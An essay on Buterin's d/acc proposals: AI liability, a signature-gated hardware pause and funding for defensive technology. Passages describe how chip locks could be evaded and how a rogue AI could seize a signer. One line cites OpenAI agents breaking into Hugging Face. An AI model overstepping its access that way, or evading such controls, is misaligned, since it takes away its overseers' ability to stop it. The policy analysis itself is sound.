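Buterin's 2023 essay hardly addressed what to do if superintelligence arrives before the defenses are ready. In January 2025, he wrote that the most convincing criticism he had heard came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that people could build everything he wanted in half a century, but they expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in about three years, and superintelligence about three years later. They concluded that governments also had to slow the dangerous work, even if this upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky superintelligence. He then considered which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away.

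### Whether people would accept a delay

In Buterin's nine polls in 2023, majorities always preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly on highly advanced AI. He mentions three platforms and three possible monopolists, which would account for the nine polls. If the three polls on each platform reached mostly the same people, he had only three separate samples. Nine separate groups with no real preference would all lean toward delay by chance about once in 512 tries, while three such groups would do so once in eight. As he describes the question, respondents also had no way to say they wanted no restriction on the technology.

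A national survey gives better evidence that Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Those figures don't show how long a delay people would accept, or whom they would trust to enforce it.

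### Making someone pay for the damage

Buterin would start with liability, which lets people sue for the damage an AI causes. He prefers it to detailed regulation, which tends to fit only the technology of its day. His example is SB-1047, a failed California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Critics called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed because the threshold exempted all but the most powerful models. But he came to think the threshold was fragile. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Newer models also use more of their computing power to answer questions and less for training.

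The effect of liability depends on who has to pay:

| Who pays | What the rule encourages | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users | AI tools that act only as their users intend | Many users can't pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous |
| Deployers, who offer a model as a service | Limits on dangerous uses | Nobody fills this role when people run an open-weight model themselves |
| Developers, who build the model | Careful training and testing | Developers can't control what others do with a published model |
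| Owners of equipment that an AI hacks | Secure computers and laboratories | A hospital with old machines may be unable to replace them or to pay |

Buterin prefers to put liability on users because they decide what the AI does. User liability also gives companies less reason to keep their models closed, check customers' identities or block whole regions.

Liability gives users with little money too little reason to prevent harm, because they can lose only what they own. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage, and a $5,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a user who owns only $50,000 has an expected loss of $500 and won't buy it. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is rich enough to be worth suing, so the company would still want to sell products that are unlikely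 to get its customers sued.

Buterin accepts that wealthier parties should sometimes pay too, and suggests a kind of tax on control. People could build things they don't control, but anyone who kept control of a system would have to use, say, 20 percent of that control for public purposes. A company that published its model would give up control and owe less. He expects deployer liability to do little good or harm with open models, though it could do harm if companies published dangerous models to avoid liability.

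Lawsuits work badly against the disasters Buterin fears most. Courts have little power over militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He also observed in 2023 that someone can release a virus without anyone being able to tell who made it. Even a very large company can lose no more than it owns, so it could not pay for a disaster that costs tens of trillions of dollars, just as a user with $50,000 could not pay for a much smaller one.

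One advantage of holding the owners of hacked equipment liable is that they are easy to find even when the attacker isn't. Buterin calls this approach underexplored and very friendly to d/acc. He mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage information defense. But he warns against putting liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits keeps small innovators out.

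### How the soft pause would work

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. The cut would fall on industrial AI hardware, the machines in large data centers, and spare laptops and phones. He describes one way to do it:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in every industrial AI machine.
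2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each hold a secret signing key.
3. Every week, each body signs a message that allows the machines to keep running.
4. Each machine goes online, checks that all three signatures are valid and runs for another week.
5. If any of the three bodies refuses to sign, every machine stops when its week runs out.

The signed message doesn't identify a particular machine, so the same signature works on all of them. The bodies might still try to send their signatures secretly to a favored army. To prevent this, the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

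Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because governments can easily exempt their own militaries from a shutdown ordered by law. He thinks having to go online every week would be annoying enough to stop governments from extending the scheme to home computers. Developers could work as usual until a crisis came.

Other plans to limit computing power treat countries unequally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its machines. Vitalik Buterin would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate. In July 2025, he wrote that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. Secure hardware would help with defense and inspections. He added that governments must not exempt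 militaries, because progress by militaries alone might increase the danger.

### How much time a cut would buy

If the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, a tenfold cut in available computing power would return training runs to their size about 1.4 years earlier (log(10)/log(5)), and a hundredfold cut to their size about 2.9 years earlier. This assumes that training runs shrink in proportion to the cut and that nothing else changes.

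But algorithms also improve, so developers can get the same result from less computing power. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports Buterin's estimate, made on 8 November 2026, that today's data centers would be able to do four years from now, "probably sooner", what bigger ones could do two years from now. If it takes exactly four years, better algorithms must contribute as much each year as bigger data centers do, which means another factor of five a year under the assumptions above. The table also shows a slower rate, a factor of three a year.

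| Cut in computing power | Hardware growth undone | Time to make up the cut if algorithms improve 3x a year | Time to make up the cut if algorithms improve 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent (tenfold) | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 99 percent (hundredfold) | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

At the faster rate, a two-year pause that cut available computing power by 90 percent would end with models more advanced than the ones that prompted it, while a 99 percent cut would keep developers below their old level throughout. The delay might be longer in practice, because algorithms would probably improve more slowly when researchers had less computing power to test their ideas.

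The end of the pause could be dangerous too. If factories kept producing machines and the world's computing power grew fivefold a year, it would be 25 times as large after two years. Ending a 90 percent cut would then increase the available computing power 250-fold in a week, the kind of sudden leap that Buterin considers the worst case. Governments could limit production during the pause, or the signers could restart the machines gradually by signing for one week in ten, then one in five. That schedule would be hard on hospitals and others who relied on the machines.

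The value of a pause of a year or two depends on how people use it. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. A two-year pause would give crews time to install lamps and sensors in many buildings. It would help software less, because it would also shut down the large models that defenders use to find flaws and write proofs, leaving them with smaller models on their own computers.

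### Whether the chips would work

Machines already in data centers have no such chip. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new industrial machine had the chip, the old machines would make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after two. Their share would take 3.3 years to fall to a tenth, low enough for a 90 percent cut, and 6.6 years to fall to a hundredth, low enough for a 99 percent cut. The critics who persuaded Buterin expected superintelligence in about six years. Governments that wanted the switch in time would therefore have to require the chips well before most people saw an emergency. Buterin also mentions existing proposals to register hardware and verify its location, which might cover some older machines.

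Owners could also try to defeat the lock, since the machines are in their own buildings. The chip needs only public keys to check signatures, so an owner can't steal a signing key from it. The owner would have to disable the check or give the chip a false date. If the chip only counted the weeks it had run, an army could keep machines switched off in a warehouse, save each week's published signatures and use them during the pause. The chip therefore needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. Buterin also wants random inspections, but a country that makes its own machines could leave out the chip and hide the machines.

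He used the DeepSeek example to show that a threshold based on training costs goes out of date, but it also weakens his proposal, because a pause that restricts hardware becomes less effective when developers learn to train good models cheaply. He still considers hardware the more durable target because AI's quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations. He argues that a 10- to 100-fold cut in computing power could decide a fast-moving battle between people and a runaway AI.

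Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to start a pause, including by mistake. Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly withholding its signature, because of a hack or a political quarrel. Suppose also that in a real emergency, each has a 50 percent chance of giving in to pressure and signing anyway. If the bodies act independently, the two possible rules compare as follows:

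| Rule | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Chance that the machines keep running in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Any two must sign | 0.1% | 50% |

Buterin's rule makes sense if failing to stop a dangerous AI is much worse than a false alarm. But it gives each signing body a veto over most of the world's AI, which is a lot of central control for a program meant to spread power. The signers would have less power than a monopoly, since they can't read anyone's data or decide who may use AI. Even so, a government with influence over one signer could threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute. An AI that took over one signer could switch off the data centers that defenders rely on while running on machines without the chip. Buterin saw the same danger in central surveillance.

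### The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, governments and companies tried to slow AI in several ways, but none used a shared switch. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the American government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In July, Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that President Trump would never create a formal licensing system for AI. Mowshowitz objected in *AI #176 Part 2* that this left companies to an arbitrary process that depended on the administration's wishes. One government decided which models to hold back and for how long, and Buterin's design is meant to remove that selective power. Keeping a finished model off the market also doesn't stop its maker from training the next one.

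The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in Congress, would create a more formal power, an emergency shutdown authority, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. He pointed out that only a single under secretary of commerce could enforce the law, so if that person had no interest in doing so, nobody else could, including the states. Under the bill, an official would have to act to stop AI, whereas Buterin's scheme would stop it by default unless three bodies agreed to let it continue.

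People inside the AI companies also asked for help in slowing down. In late July, *Pacing the Frontier* (Chen, 2026) explained why they turned to Washington. Roughly six organizations in the world can train a leading model, and a company that stopped alone would expect the others to continue. The danger would then remain, in the hands of people who may worry about it less.

josefely's essay describes the same problem between countries. Suppose each of two countries gets 10 points if both slow down, 4 if both race, 12 if it races alone and 0 if it slows alone. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing, so both race and get 4. Now suppose inspectors can spot cheating within a month of a two-year agreement, and the other country then races too. The cheater gets the high payoff for one month and the low one for 23, an average of about 4.3, so keeping the agreement is better. Verification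 is what makes a slowdown stable in this example, and Buterin's chips are one way to provide it.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination within the industry, and finally cooperation between countries. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued against slowing down two days earlier, and Parekh says Washington and Beijing declined the idea. By early December, Amodei had published a second part that set out what AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, according to Mowshowitz. These commitments can begin much sooner than a hardware scheme, but a company can drop them whenever a rival pulls ahead.

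Frances reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures, 28 of which would limit data center construction if approved. Senator Bernie Sanders then called for a national moratorium. Five days after the vote, Buterin defended the movement against what he called a "strong emotional reaction", and said he could make his case "without any controversial 'doomer arguments'". He expected the delay to be short, and argued that people need the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also thought slowing AI by a year would delay other science by much less than a year, since research has many other bottlenecks. He concluded that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good".

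Buterin's argument depends on defense gaining more from a year's delay than science loses. That seems likely for air filters, which people can install without better AI, and less likely for verified software, which improves as AI does. Local bans on new data centers differ from his soft pause because they leave existing machines running and companies can build elsewhere.

Buterin has also proposed a compromise between people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. According to RT's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), from Russian state media, he said in July that the two sides start from very different assumptions about the speed and reach of progress. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a Hebrew news report, describes his proposed "slowdown triggers". Countries and companies would agree in advance on conditions that would temporarily halt AI development, such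 as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI. Development would continue as usual until one of those conditions was met. He also urged Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use their social networks to help bring about international agreements.

People who think the dangers are remote should find such a deal easy to accept, since they expect its conditions never to be met. It would also limit the three signers' discretion by giving them a rule to follow. The difficulty is judging whether a condition has been met. Unemployment figures are public, but people would argue over whether the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face showed a loss of control. A pandemic might have nothing to do with AI. If it were an attack by an AI, a pause that began after the outbreak would come too late to prevent it.

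Any serious pause faces two objections. The first is that governments might not agree to it. Plan A, published in July 2026 by the *AI 2027* team, proposes slowing AI through international agreement. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the leading criticisms, beginning with the claim that America would never do it. Buterin's chips need similar cooperation from the United States and China, years before the emergency. The second objection is that a pause might not end when planned. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapid progress relies on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding. The post treats never building superintelligence as worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Buterin would not go that far, but he also thinks long delays in technology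 do great harm. Investors might also demand higher returns as soon as governments had the power to switch their machines off.

Buterin doesn't expect either liability or the hardware pause to last. He wrote in 2025 that laptops would probably be able to do in five years what supercomputers could do at the time, and his scheme deliberately exempts laptops. He therefore calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" that buy time to build the defenses.

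## Paying for defensive technology

A pause helps defense only if somebody pays people to build defenses while it lasts. Suppose an air filter costs an office manager $100 a year and prevents $80 worth of illness among her staff and another $200 worth among their families and fellow commuters. The total benefit is nearly three times the price, but she won't buy the filter because most of that benefit goes to people who don't pay her.

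D/acc's preference for open source makes defensive technology harder to fund. Patents let a company recover the cost of developing a vaccine by stopping others from copying it, and a group that publishes its recipe gives up that protection. In his January 2025 essay, Buterin admitted that avoiding central points of control gets in the way of many traditional business models. He thinks open-source businesses can succeed, and says several groups he has funded run them, but he also says some important projects need continuing support.

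Nielsen asked how Buterin would change the market, and Buterin's partial answer is to find better ways of funding such public goods. He accepts the criticisms that governments have used the idea to justify heavy-handed central planning and that the money often goes to insiders or to whatever sounds good. He wants a method that funds public goods about as accurately and fairly as markets fund private ones.

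### Balvi and Buterin's own grants

So far, much of the money has come from Buterin. In 2020, the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent him about half of all its tokens to generate hype. According to Unchained, he destroyed about 90 percent of them and donated the rest. Some of the donation went to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, started in April 2021 to help India through Covid.

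CryptoRelief later sent back $100 million of the proceeds. Buterin said he had co-founded Balvi to spend it, with advice from scientists, on riskier projects that might bring larger benefits, according to an announcement quoted in *Vitalik creates USD100m org to fund covid science and relief*. CryptoRelief then made a second commitment, of $100 million according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* and $90 million according to Unchained. Buterin and Nailwal insisted on "maximal viable open-source" for anything they funded.

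Balvi's first grants came in May 2022 and totaled more than $6.5 million, according to BlockTempo's *Vitalik to donate over 6.5 million for covid fund Balvi* (2022). RaDVaC, the volunteer vaccine group, received $2.5 million. A Long Covid research group received $3 million and set aside $2 million of it for biomedical studies. Millionminer's *Vitalik Buterins fund donates 15M in USD to airborne pathogen research* (2023) reports that Balvi gave over $15 million to more than ten projects in its first two rounds, with the largest grant at $5.3 million. Balvi then gave another $15 million for research on airborne pathogens. Kimberly Prather of the University of California, San Diego, wrote in March 2023 that she wanted to connect this science with education and measures to improve indoor air.

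A smaller project shows why such work needs a donor. Kashif Pirzada, a Canadian doctor, built a map of carbon dioxide levels in Toronto's public places. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a high level suggests poor ventilation. BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor's startup* says Balvi's money would help his team make the map open source. The map is most useful to people with weak immune systems choosing which shopping mall to visit, and malls with bad air would be unlikely to pay to appear on it.

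Balvi published its digital wallet's address, so anyone can see where the money goes. The payments don't show whether the money did any good, and RaDVaC has yet to show that its vaccine prevents disease. Balvi fits the open part of d/acc better than the decentralized part, because one donor and his advisers chose the projects. The donor's wealth came from an accident that other funders can't repeat.

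In early 2026 Buterin committed 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, from his own holdings. Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Puts $45M Into Open Source Privacy* valued this at about $45 million, to be spent over several years on privacy technology, open hardware, and software that people can verify. COINTURK NEWS valued it at about $40 million in March, when Buterin contrasted the commitment with the Future of Life Institute's campaign for regulation. The difference may be due to changes in the price of ether. The $45 million figure implies a price of about $2,750 per ether, and a fall to $2,000 would leave about $33 million. Such changes make it hard for a laboratory to plan five years of salaries.

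### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding lets a crowd, rather than a rich donor, choose which projects get money. Each person gives what she likes, and a shared pool tops up the donations. To set a project's total, the formula adds up the square roots of its donations and squares the sum. A project is due $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. When the pool is too small to cover every top-up, they all shrink in proportion. The formula also rewards anyone who can split $100 among 100 fake accounts, so organizers need some way to check that donors are real people.

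Many participants hated Buterin's proposal for a "negative vote" on Gitcoin Grants, which would have let people pay to reduce a project's funding. One simple version subtracts the square root of each opponent's payment from the sum of the supporters' square roots. If 20 opponents paid $1 each against the project with 100 supporters, that sum would fall from 100 to 80, and the project's funding from $10,000 to 80², or $6,400. Letting opponents remove $3,600 by spending $20 invites feuds.

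Buterin himself complains that quadratic funding soon becomes a popularity contest. Projects must campaign for donations, and visible apps get money while the obscure code they depend on gets none. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, instead lets a small group of experts reward past work. This reduces campaigning but gives projects more to gain from befriending the experts. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) reports that such methods distributed over $150 million in six years. It lists three questions as still unresolved: when the money should flow, whose preferences should count and how to measure results.

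### Deep funding: AI fills in what jurors don't judge

Deep funding is Buterin's latest attempt, and it gives AI a large role. He starts from the observation that people are bad at broad questions about value. In a famous study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. He thinks they do better when comparing two things, so the method works as follows:

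1. Organizers list the projects and the other software that each one relies on. This is the dependency graph.
2. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates how much each project contributed.
3. Each juror gets a small random sample of pairs, and says which project in each pair mattered more and by how much.
4. A program finds the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. That mix sets all the payments, including those for projects no juror looked at.

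A $100,000 fund might be divided among a programming language, a wallet and a code library. One model splits the money 60, 20 and 20 percent, and another splits it 30, 30 and 40. If a juror compares only the language and the wallet and says the language mattered twice as much, the best mix is 60 percent of the first model's split and 40 percent of the second's.

| Juror's answer: language compared with wallet | Weight on first model | Language | Wallet | Library |
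|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times as valuable | 50% | $45,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 times | 60% | $48,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 |
| 5 times | 100% | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The library gets $10,000 less in the bottom row than in the top row, although nobody judged it. Each project also passes part of its money to the software it relies on. If jurors decide that 75 percent of the language's value is original, the language keeps $36,000 of its $48,000 in the middle row and passes on the other $12,000. This way, an obscure volunteer can be paid without campaigning.

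### What the pilot rounds found

The initial pilot had $170,000 for projects and $80,000 for prizes, according to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*. In *deepfunding jury analysis*, kronosapiens (2025) examined 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's main projects, they chose the same winner 63 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 89 percent for the more varied software that those projects depend on.

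These figures rest on 60 pairs and 28 pairs. Jurors choosing at random would agree on at least 63 percent of 60 pairs about once in 40 tries, so the agreement is probably real but weak. If each pair had a right answer and jurors erred independently, 63 percent agreement would mean that each juror was right about three-quarters of the time. But friends with the same prejudices would also agree, so agreement doesn't show that the jurors were right.

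Buterin hoped that asking jurors only a few questions would let them think about each for a long time. The median juror took 2.8 minutes on the main projects, and kronosapiens found little sign that jurors who took longer judged better. These times are rough estimates based on the gaps between votes.

The ratios jurors gave were a bigger problem than their choices of winner. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the median juror called one project 5 times as valuable as the other, while the combined answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. That is the difference between the bottom and top rows of the example above. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Solidity received roughly a quarter of all the funding, which the juror could not have foreseen.

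Jurors liked the project summaries in Verdict, a new interface built in late 2025, but only about 20 people completed the process, even after Buterin publicized it. Most of the data came from people the organizers knew and had messaged personally, and nearly all the judgments about underlying software came from sessions in which an organizer sat with a developer. This brings back some of the insider influence that deep funding was meant to remove. The proposed remedy is to require someone from every project to take part before the project can receive money. Those people know the software best, but they also have a financial stake in the result.

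### Who steers the models

Buterin describes the method as a market of AIs that is the engine while humans steer. Verdict weakened human control by showing jurors an AI's recommended answer beside each comparison. Its designer based the recommendations on an existing set of weights and told the AI to depart from them less than 10 percent of the time. The project summaries drew on the same ranking. A juror who follows the advice will favor models that resemble those weights, and the models will seem to match jurors' own judgments better than they do. Asking jurors for their answers before showing them the AI's would avoid much of this bias.

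Model builders can also optimize for the scoring rule. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin described relying on the 2025 contest's data and scoring formula "instead of trying to guess what jurors are thinking". This is a sensible way to win and breaks no rule, but it favors copying the jury's quirks over finding out what matters.

The library's owner could also cheat by submitting a third model that gives the language 40 percent, the wallet 20 and the library 40. This model matches the juror's answer of "2 times" perfectly, so her answer gives no reason to prefer the honest mix, and the library could collect $40,000 instead of $28,000. Random sampling deters this only if jurors are likely to check the library. In the latest round, jurors made no judgments about the software that 80 of the 98 main projects rely on, according to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*,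 so the models had to extrapolate from the other 18.

A model also largely determined which projects could enter that round, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Jurors can't correct for a missing project if they never see it. In another contest, 11 models predicted how a grants round would divide $1.5 million, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. A model that predicts donors' choices well will reproduce their preference for popular projects.

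Deep funding has so far paid for Ethereum's software, where files record which programs depend on which others. No such file lists the earlier papers, donated samples and laboratory skill that a vaccine relies on. Buterin hopes to extend methods like deep funding to open-source science, but someone would first have to map these dependencies, and their choices would influence who gets paid.

### Investors and open source

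Venture capital avoids the jury problem, since investors lose their own money when they choose badly. On 20 May 2024, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a small London program for founders of defensive companies, starting that September. Clifford called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch". Entrepreneur First would pay participants' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest. It would then put in $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million. Another $125,000 would convert into shares later, on terms as good as the company gave any later investor of the same kind. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in credits for its cloud service, the program's exclusive cloud partner.

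Clifford's announcement sets no conditions about open source or who controls the product. His questions for founders were close to Buterin's, including how to preserve "a shared sense of reality" and how to detect pandemics. Clifford now works at Anthropic. According to his website, companies built at Entrepreneur First are worth over $16 billion. That total covers all its programs, and the site doesn't identify which companies, if any, came from the defensive program, so the figure isn't evidence that the program worked.

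A founder with investors has reasons to make a product less open. A free scam detector that runs on the user's phone might protect the most people, while a subscription service that reads messages on the company's servers might earn the most. Code already published under an open license stays available, but the company can close later versions, leaving volunteers to maintain the old one. Buterin's examples of open-source businesses show that this isn't inevitable. A funder could also require openness in the contract, as Balvi tried to do, although the word "viable" leaves a company room to argue.

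Grant programs are also moving toward investment. In early 2026, the draft *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing Gitcoin's large general rounds with three to five smaller campaigns a year on parts of d/acc. Gitcoin would pay projects as they reached milestones, partly in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The stated aim is for Gitcoin to gain from successful projects and not just give money away. One option for choosing projects is an internal committee. A commenter pointed out that the plan seemed to offer about $150,000 in matching funds, compared with more than $1 million for Gitcoin's running costs in 2026.
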